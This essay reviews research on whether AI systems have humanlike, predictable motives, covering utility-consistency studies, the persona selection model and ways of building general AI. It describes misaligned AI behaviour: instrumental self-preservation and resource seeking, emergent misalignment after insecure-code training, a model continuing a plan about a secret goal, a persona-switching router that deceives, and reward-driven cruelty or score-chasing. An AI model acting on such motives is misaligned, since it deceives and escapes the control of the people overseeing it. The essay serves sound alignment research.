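### Using your own mind as a model

People have long disagreed about how we predict each other. One view is that we use an unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Another is that we use our own minds as a model, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human empathy began. In a 1982 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked who would be more upset, a traveller who missed a flight by five minutes or one who missed it by half an hour. Nearly everyone chose the first. Few people have a theory of missed flights, which suggests that they answered by imagining themselves as the traveller.

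If people rely heavily on this second method, it will work badly on a mind built differently. A thought such as "the shop closes at six" leads to action only in combination with the rest of a mind, including its habits, skills and sense of what matters. When you hear that a friend has this thought, you supply the rest from your own mind, usually without noticing. If an AI reaches general ability through very different internal machinery, you have nothing suitable to supply. You can still learn how it usually behaves, but, as Pachocki's argument suggested, that is a weak guide to what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

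The argument is one half of a dilemma. If the first general AI works like a human mind inside, people can understand it, but its abilities may grow very quickly because software is easy to copy and enlarge. If it doesn't, people will find it hard to tell what it is trying to do, and therefore hard to make it try to do what they want.

The second half seems plausible for the parts of a mind that nobody knows how to describe explicitly. It is weaker where the task constrains behaviour. A mathematical proof has to be valid whoever writes it, and a trade has to be acceptable to the other side. People also learn to handle animals quite unlike themselves, such as bees, although bees are easier to handle because they don't invent new projects.

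In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The gardener obsessed with Tuesdays and the one with the indescribable goal both need electricity, money and working carts. An observer who can't imagine being either gardener can still predict that both will try to secure these things.

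This lets folk psychology predict some of what even a very strange mind will do, but only roughly. The predictions don't cover how much electricity the AI will take or what it would give up to get more, and an AI that knows more than people do may find a use for something that nobody thought to guard. They also depend on the AI having a goal that lasts long enough to be worth preparing for. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to the first two gardeners but hardly at all to the third, so it is important to know whether AI systems have stable preferences.

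### Testing whether preferences hang together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders and then looked for a single scale of value, called a utility function, that could account for the answers. In their model, the value of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the chance of preferring x to y is

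P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability between 0 and 1.

The larger the model, the better this scale predicted choices the researchers had held back. The largest models also had very few cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but these models produced one in less than 1 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

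In the finding that drew most attention, researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this rate from its answers about which "state of the world" it would prefer, not from any trade it made. The question did not say that choosing one outcome would prevent the other. When a critic reran the comparisons with prompts saying that the people in the other option would die, the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Defenders reply that the new wording describes different outcomes, so the answers should change somewhat. Still, a ranking can be very consistent under one wording without predicting well what the model would do in an emergency.

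There is also evidence against a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, then under a single ranking with random noise it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. For example, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

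Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several rankings, each consistent in itself, and answer from a different one each time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, though one model, Gemma 4 31B, needed only one for the car dilemmas. The extra rankings don't always represent rival values, since one small model needed nearly five to account for its answers to a factual question about which of two American cities had more people. All seven models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out the greater consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger ones.

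### From choosing to acting

A stable ranking of outcomes supports a folk-psychological explanation of a model only if the ranking affects what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first inferred each model's ranking of outcomes in areas such as animal species and public policies, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translate Chinese into English. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged best. The outcome was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low, and a panel of other models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

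The panel preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the panel preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. So the models responded to instructions and to obvious moral cues, but not to their own rankings of outcomes.

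Other tests do find that preferences affect what models do. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that earns a donation depends on who will receive it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, the models chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference tended to be bigger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain it, since many customers want AI precisely for tedious work. It is therefore useful to predict that a model will avoid boring jobs, whether or not anything in the model resembles boredom.

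More capable models also had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left those models out, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation without them was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

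Preferences measured in one setting also predict behaviour imperfectly in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final rounds of games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were off, most consistently about how much money the models would take for themselves. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that models fall short of maximising expected utility, but argues that treating them as having beliefs and utilities still helps to separate their factual errors from misplaced preferences.

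### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

Most of these experiments involve short choices, whereas a general AI would work on long projects. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or inconsistently. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model outputs 14 every time. Another outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half. The average squared error is 16 in both cases, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same idea to the probabilities models assigned to each option.

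Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

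Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That is a reasonable guess about the tasks they tested, but inconsistent results don't show that a system has no goal. A beginner at chess, for example, wants to win every game but makes different mistakes in each one. All the main measurements also compare answers with a known target, so they can't detect a hidden aim unrelated to that target. The researchers also worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, consistent error could dominate as the model improves.

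Variance is easier to remove than a wrong goal. Averaging many answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Averaging can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted, but the agent could plan several times before acting. A developer who adds such checks to make an agent reliable might also make its behavior easier to explain by its goals, whatever those are.

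### Reading beliefs and desires from the inside

All these tests infer preferences from what models say and do, as Davidson's interpreter would. Researchers can also look inside a network, which puts them closer to Lewis's position with Karl. Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would use an AI's internal state to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move.

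Many current tools for interpreting neural networks detect only concepts, and Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even a whole statement is ambiguous without the network's attitude towards it, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

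Some methods already recover something like a belief. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they changed the activity so that a black piece read as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Goals are harder to recover, because training a classifier requires examples with known answers, and nobody has an independent list of a network's goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and in large models these did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's forced choices. But the researchers took the correct answers from those same choices, so any flaw in the forced-choice method carries over to the classifier.

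Chalmers expects the project to take decades and accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be replaced by more precise categories. He also allows that some contents may need a new notation because no human sentence expresses them. A log for the first gardener would show the Tuesday goal straight away. The second gardener's log would show a symbol in place of the goal, but engineers could still trace which actions followed from it. The third gardener's log would show one goal in the morning and another in the afternoon, which would keep the staff from looking for a secret plan.

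## Does learning from human writing give an AI human motives?

Anyone recording a language model's goals would have to decide whose goals to record. A model that continues a crime novel has to keep track of what the detective and the murderer want, but neither goal has to affect how it treats its users. A chatbot also speaks as a character, the helpful assistant. If that character's goals steer the system, an AI could pick up fairly human motives from human writing without ever having experienced hunger or childhood. If the character is only a performance, its familiar way of talking is poor evidence of what the system will do.

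### From predicting text to playing a part

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in detail that the character an AI plays largely determines its behavior. All three work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mostly write about. They can examine early versions of Claude that outsiders never see, but they are also describing their employer's product. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

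Marks and colleagues start their argument with what a model needs in order to predict text. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs to be able to multiply. To continue a story, it needs to represent, at least roughly, what the characters believe and want. In one story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model after pretraining only), Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. That ending makes sense only if David has a motive that Linda doesn't know about. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model can simulate in this way.

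Even before post-training, a base model can play an assistant to some extent. Engineers give it text formatted as a conversation between a user and a helpful AI, and it predicts the AI's next line. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces lines the developers prefer. Marks and colleagues call the AI character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that writes its lines.

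They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. After pretraining, the network in effect holds many hypotheses about this character. When training rewards response y to input x, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and the others lose it, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

Suppose a network initially assigns a 90 percent probability to the Assistant being honest and 10 percent to its being a flatterer. Training then rewards lavish praise for a bad poem. An honest assistant would write such praise 10 percent of the time, and a flatterer 80 percent. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching rate gives 0.09 for honest and 0.08 for flatterer, so the probability of a flatterer rises from 10 to 47 percent. The network has learned something about the Assistant's character as well as about poems. Gradient descent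 does not literally do this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think that the strict version of the comparison is too strong. But the comparison explains why they expect training on one narrow behavior to affect others.

Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation then narrows. On this account, you predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour can be predicted this way.

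### Lessons that spread

Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. Afterward, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Such answers were fairly rare, but more common than before the training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is less puzzling if the model learned about a character rather than only a bad coding habit, since someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious.

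Training a model on insecure code no longer made it broadly malicious when researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The result seems the most persuasive on their list. The code was the same both times, so it is hard to argue that bad code simply damages a network.

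In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, a critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so if the model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said it had correctly inferred a careless programmer. One of the paper's writers replied that the training code did not look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples added, unasked, a command giving every user of the computer full access to a file. The critic answered that lazy programmers do that too.

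As the critic says, a successful prediction is worth more than an explanation after the fact, but some of the results are hard to explain both ways. Even the critic admitted that this was harder to do with another experiment by Betley's group, which trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states.

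Researchers have also found traces of these characters inside networks. Miles Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the misalignment. Amplifying the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in networks' activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like the Assistant. The direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Much of the Assistant's character was therefore present before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

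The characters an AI can learn from human writing are not all human, or all nice. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so an AI could get the motive from human writing.

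### Inhuman mistakes

Some model behaviour doesn't look like anything a character would do. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was wrong, and then apologised and said it was correct.

Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network that writes the Assistant's part. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better, and in the same way a network that handles decimals badly will write an Assistant that gets them wrong. When the Assistant denies that 3 + 5 = 8, they guess that training taught the network two conflicting things about the character: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to say no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick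 questions. A commenter suggested another reason for the "no", which is that most equations of the form X + Y = Z are false.

These explanations are plausible but convenient. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory, and inhuman behaviour is just a failed attempt at humanlike behaviour, very little could count against it. One thing that would, according to Marks and colleagues, is text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if a novelist were using the numbers in the dialogue to send coded messages. Nothing suggests that the mistake about 9.11 serves such a purpose.

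Even if they are right, the mistakes matter to anyone who relies on the system. An AI could have the intentions of a conscientious accountant and still make errors that no accountant would make. Such an AI would be strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense even though its motives were ordinary.

### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning to predict people is very different from becoming like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online material for their book, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar very well without getting drunk herself. If someone also kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as gradient descent adjusts a network, an adjustment that made her drunk would make her predictions worse. She might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol, and the person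 adjusting her brain would learn not to make that change again. If she later acts out one of the drunks on request, she is still sober.

Some people think a language model is even further from the characters it plays than an actress is from hers. An actress playing an angry woman can draw on her own past anger, a shortcut the model lacks.

The argument is right about drunkenness, but drunkenness is a special case because it makes people worse at predicting. It is hard to predict the results of a skill without having the skill. If the bar were full of careful accountants, the actress would have to add up a column of figures carefully herself to predict what one of them would write at the bottom.

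Pretraining on human writing might produce a network that can pursue almost anybody's goals but has no particular reason to favour any of them. It would be like an actress who has to predict a strong chess player's next move. She has to work out which moves lead to a win, so she needs a real ability to pursue a goal. But she doesn't need to want that player to win, and a minute later she will do the same for the opponent.

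Post-training is much less even-handed than pretraining. It adjusts the network almost entirely on the Assistant's lines, and often scores them by how well they work rather than by how well they match what somebody once wrote. It is as if the actress played one part every night for years, and someone rewired her brain after each performance according to the reviews. She stayed sober because drunkenness would have spoiled her work. But if she plays a programmer who cares whether the customer's program runs, really caring wouldn't spoil her work. It might not be necessary either, since a cold but well-informed actress could get the same reviews. The actress argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone produces a human sort of mind, but much less reason to doubt that post-training can make a character's motives the network's own.

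Some evidence suggests that playing one part changes a network in ways that prediction does not. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model gives one next word nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many words. Every model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the one they compared most closely, showed almost no such difference.

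They also followed the model OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. After training on example answers, it treated its own text differently only when that text appeared as the Assistant's words. After the next stage, which used pairs of answers with one marked as better, it did so wherever the text appeared. Post-trained models also settled on a topic before writing the first word of an answer to an open-ended prompt, while base models did not.

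A model can recognise its own text without having a character's motives, and the models also did so when all of them were playing pirates. But they were most certain in the default Assistant role, which is hard to explain if the Assistant is just another character for them to predict. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what in these systems could count as a mind, likewise treats the post-trained Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one fleeting role among many.

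Emotions provide a more direct test of the actress argument. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also from Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the network's activity over the stories for each emotion to find a pattern for it. They then had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

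When the researchers added the "blissful" pattern while the network was reading about an activity, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. It is as if the actress's knowledge of hostility in other people changed what she herself would agree to do. But the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that represented the Assistant's own mood. The patterns followed whichever emotion mattered to the text at that point, including other people's. That is closer to what you would expect of an actress, though Sofroniew and colleagues note that a network can also keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text.

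Yudkowsky and Soares write of an AI that expresses beautiful sentiments, "It wouldn't be real." If they mean that the AI would feel nothing, these experiments can't show whether they are right. But a motive in the sense used here only has to guide behavior, and the emotion patterns do guide choices. It is less clear whether the Assistant's kindness would still guide the system's behavior in situations far from its training.

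### Is borrowing easier than inventing?

Marks and colleagues think that gradient descent can more easily reuse a character the network has already learned than develop new goals. By the end of pretraining, a network can already represent many agents who pursue goals in varied circumstances. Post-training mostly trains it to behave as a helpful, knowledgeable person would, which it can do by drawing on what it has already learned. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of starting again each time.

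This is a good argument about the start of training but a weaker one about the end. Networks that start from random numbers have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games, so they must have learned to pursue goals without imitating a character. Researchers disagree about how much language models learn from scratch in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to acquire real skill at hard chess puzzles. They accept that much more post-training could produce aims that belong to no persona, especially if models are trained on work unlike conversation, such as running machinery in hundreds of scattered factories.

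Heavy training might also distort the Assistant rather than replace it. A commenter on the essay expected reinforcement learning to change the meaning of words like "honest" until they no longer interfered with the task. On this view, the result would still descend from the Assistant, as a whale's flipper descends from a leg, but it might not resemble any character anyone has written about. It would then make little sense to ask whether the goals belonged to the Assistant or to the network.

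*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, accepts the persona model but predicts that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Human writing makes it clear that a kind character making coffee wouldn't kick a baby out of the way, but no text describes a kind superintelligence dealing with things that people have no concepts for. The network would have to extrapolate, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is nothing like the way people's values develop as they grow up. A commenter replied that the motives strengthened in training would probably persist, since a model never reaches a point where it discovers that it is superintelligent and has to guess how such a being behaves. The objection is less serious for the first general AI. If that system is about as capable as a person in most ways, human writing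 is full of characters at its level, though few of them run as a thousand copies or forget everything between conversations.

### From shoggoth to operating system

People who accept that chatbots play a character still disagree about what, if anything, is behind it. On the masked shoggoth view, the network has inscrutable aims of its own and only plays the character, called the Assistant. The name comes from a popular cartoon of a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories holding up a smiley-face mask. An actor playing Hamlet could use the part to campaign for higher actors' pay, and a shoggoth could similarly use its performance to pursue aims nobody would recognise. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, it might stop playing the Assistant. Studying the Assistant would then reveal little about what the system will do when the stakes are high.

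The operating system view is at the other extreme. On this view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation, and only the Assistant pursues goals. The network has no plans for the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have no plans for people. Supporters can accept that post-training makes small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as these don't introduce new goals.

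The router view lies in between. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep people talking. The network might learn to keep several personas ready, estimate how bored the user is, and switch personas when the estimate gets too high. None of the personas aims to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole does. That aim follows fairly directly from what the developers rewarded, but nobody would find it by studying the personas one at a time.

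A router could even deceive people without any character telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A detector for lying characters would miss the second method.

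Marks and colleagues present these views as points on a spectrum. One piece of evidence they give against a strong shoggoth view is that post-trained models show few signs of having aims outside their conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as though the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. This is only modest evidence, because a shoggoth that was waiting for a chance to act would have little reason to reveal itself there.

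### A loaded coin

In another experiment, the Assistant's preferences did show up where the Assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude's favourite tasks in earlier tests. If it lands tails, the user will ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to predict it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time, "tails" 1 percent, and something else the rest of the time. It also favoured the side linked to the preferred task across 50 versions of the message, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. The base model usually stayed near 50 percent for each side.

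A fair coin's outcome doesn't depend on Claude's preferences, so a pure predictor shouldn't favor the side Claude prefers. The result therefore counts against the strictest operating system view, on which post-training leaves the network a pure predictor. A looser version could survive if the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, including other people's lines. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. They offer no explanation based on the router view, and it isn't obvious how a mechanism that only chooses who speaks would bias a coin flip.

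The experiment may be evidence of a preference outside the Assistant's own lines. But even if something behind the mask is biasing the coin, it is doing so to avoid poisoning a city, which is a motive people can understand.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test with 400 messages on three families of models that anyone can download. Base models showed little preference at nearly every size. Post-trained models mostly leaned towards the harmless task, and the lean tended to grow with model size within each family, although one small model leaned slightly the other way. In one version of OLMo, the lean appeared when developers began training on pairs of chat answers with one marked as better. It never appeared in a sister version whose pairs compared the quality of reasoning instead. This suggests that the lean comes from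 training on how an assistant should behave rather than from post-training in general.

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had trained to give bad advice about medicine, dangerous sports or money. The users in that training data asked ordinary, harmless questions, so the data gave no reason to expect worse users. Yet in one mid-sized model, the share going to the harmless side fell from about 81 percent to 55 percent after training on the sports or the money advice. In a smaller model, the same training brought the share to just over 40 percent, making the harmful task the more likely result. The coin's results seem to depend on the Assistant's character, even when that character turns bad.

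Nguyen acknowledges that this still doesn't show whether the character's preferences are leaking or the predictor itself has acquired preferences. The losing task in these tests was always harmful, so post-training may simply teach networks to steer away from text heading toward harmful content. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a recipe for anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject.

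Avoiding harm can't explain all such behavior, though. *Value Leakage* reports that when GPT-5.5 was told to choose between activities at random and ignore its preferences, its choices still had a correlation of 0.82 with those preferences. When it could use the computer's clock to generate a random number, it often decided which activity the number stood for only after seeing it, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a tool that flipped a fair coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. But GPT-5.5 was speaking as the Assistant throughout, and some of its preferences may have been guesses about what would be best for the user. A more telling test would be to have the model complete a message from a user whose coin flip decides between two harmless tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that bores it.

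### What current tools might miss

The evidence from inside networks may make the Assistant look more familiar than it is. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers find mainly what is easiest to see. Representations that a network keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it develops during post-training. If so, the features researchers identify will mostly come from pretraining, and the persona model will seem better supported than it is.

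Researchers often work out what a pattern of activity stands for by looking at the texts that make it most active. A pattern for panic responds to thousands of passages about frightened people, whose common theme is obvious. But a pattern that a network developed while learning to manage a week-long programming job might respond to things that a person wouldn't recognise as a group, like the freight planner's shipments. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1 percent of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model, but the researchers could count only the features their tools detected. Even if the count were complete, a single new feature could have a large effect on what the system does.

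## Which ways of building a general AI lead away from the human pattern?

How much of the human pattern an AI keeps depends on how its developers build it, and a general AI need not be a language model. Developers could build one in at least five ways, which differ in where its motives would come from.

| Route | What would supply the motives | What would be human about them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a human brain | The person whose brain it was | Nearly everything, at first |
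| Language model with light post-training | Characters in human writing | The character's traits and aims |
| Language model with heavy reinforcement learning | Those characters, plus whatever earns a high score | Probably less as the scored training grows |
| Brain-like design | A reward function that engineers write, and the AI's own experience | Whatever engineers write in or the AI picks up from people |
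| Self-play from scratch | The score | The choice of score |

The leading laboratories build language models and train them with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. Other ways of building a general AI still help to show what makes a motive human.

### Copied brains, self-play and brain-like designs

An accurate copy of a human brain, running on a computer, would start with the motives of the person it came from. Engineers wouldn't need to know how friendship or pride works, because they would copy the circuits for both. The copy would need a simulated body, or at least the signals from one. Without leptin, a hormone that curbs hunger, it might feel as if it were starving. A copy that ran a hundred times faster than its old friends might also come to want things that nobody has wanted before. But those desires would grow out of human ones, and a person could probably understand how.

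AlphaZero is at the opposite extreme. It learned by playing against itself, and people gave it the rules and the score but no examples of play. Yet its motive, if it has one, is the easiest of all to state: it plays to win. Tasks such as running a hospital lack a board game's exact rules, unlimited practice and indisputable score, so to train a general AI this way, somebody would have to build a simulated world and decide what to reward in it.

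An AI might learn something other than what its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how an agent's goals carry over to new settings. An AI trained without human writing or pictures might find different features salient than people do, and this difference in perception would give it motives that seem odd to us.

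The brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes describes, which nobody has built yet, would learn the way people do but would not necessarily share any of their motives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he divides this learning into two processes. The first is learning how the world works. If someone tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for example, you know more but want the same things as before. The second is learning what to want, guided by a built-in reward function. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you will want to do it again.

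The longer an AI keeps learning what to want, the more closely its desires fit the reward function, including the parts that engineers got wrong. If human approval earns reward, for example, the AI may work out that it can kidnap people's families and demand approval. Engineers could stop updating the AI's desires at some point, but it would then have to apply old desires to situations they don't suit, and Byrnes offers no clean solution to this dilemma.

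Byrnes thinks people partly avoid learning that hidden cruelty benefits them because their brains don't update their sense of compassion after every experience. Most people would refuse to let a supernatural being vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for their spouse, even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of the suffering is unpleasant in itself. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its sense of compassion only when other people are physically present, so getting away with cruelty at a distance doesn't weaken it. An AI rewarded only for what others can observe has no such protection, and if it gets away with small violations, it will learn that violations are rewarded. A design modelled on the brain could therefore end up with less human motives than a language model.

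### What post-training does to human-likeness

A language model starts close to people, at least in what it has learned to write. According to the persona selection model, light post-training mostly selects a character that the network has already learned. A commenter in the forum discussion *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that this description may fit weak reinforcement learning but "completely breaks" under strong reinforcement learning, which favours any strategy that scores well, whether or not it resembles a person's. The commenter also asks where the change happens and how to measure it.

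In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could predict what each participant did in hundreds of psychology experiments. The transcripts covered 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model that predicts people well has to allow for such mistakes.

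The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. In nearly every case, the post-trained version predicted people's responses less well. They measured the drop as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average drop was 0.11 after training to follow instructions, 0.14 after training to reason step by step and 0.07 after training to handle images. Post-trained models tend to be more confident in their answers, but that can't fully explain the drop. Their top guesses also matched people's responses less often, which wouldn't happen if they had only become more confident in the same answers.

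The gap has grown with newer models. For instruction training it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, pretraining made the base models better at predicting human behaviour, while post-training took away more of their resemblance to it. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and typical mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

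All of these effects are small. Even the Qwen3.5 gap is below 0.2, the size researchers conventionally call small. Two bell curves of scores separated by that gap would overlap by about 94 percent. The study also measures behaviour in experiments, and we can't infer a system's motives from whether it presses the correct key for "seaplane". A post-trained model may also do worse partly because it answers as the Assistant, who knows that seaplanes exist.

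Post-training can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of psychology experiments. On tasks it had never seen, fine-tuning improved its predictions by 0.28 on average, more than any of the average losses. (Telling models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.) So the loss of human-likeness comes from what developers choose to train for. They could choose differently, though few customers will pay for an assistant that makes human mistakes.

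### Aims that come from the scoring

Heavy reinforcement learning could remove human quirks, but it could also give a model the unintended aim of pleasing whatever scores it. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score behave the same way as long as helping earns the high score.

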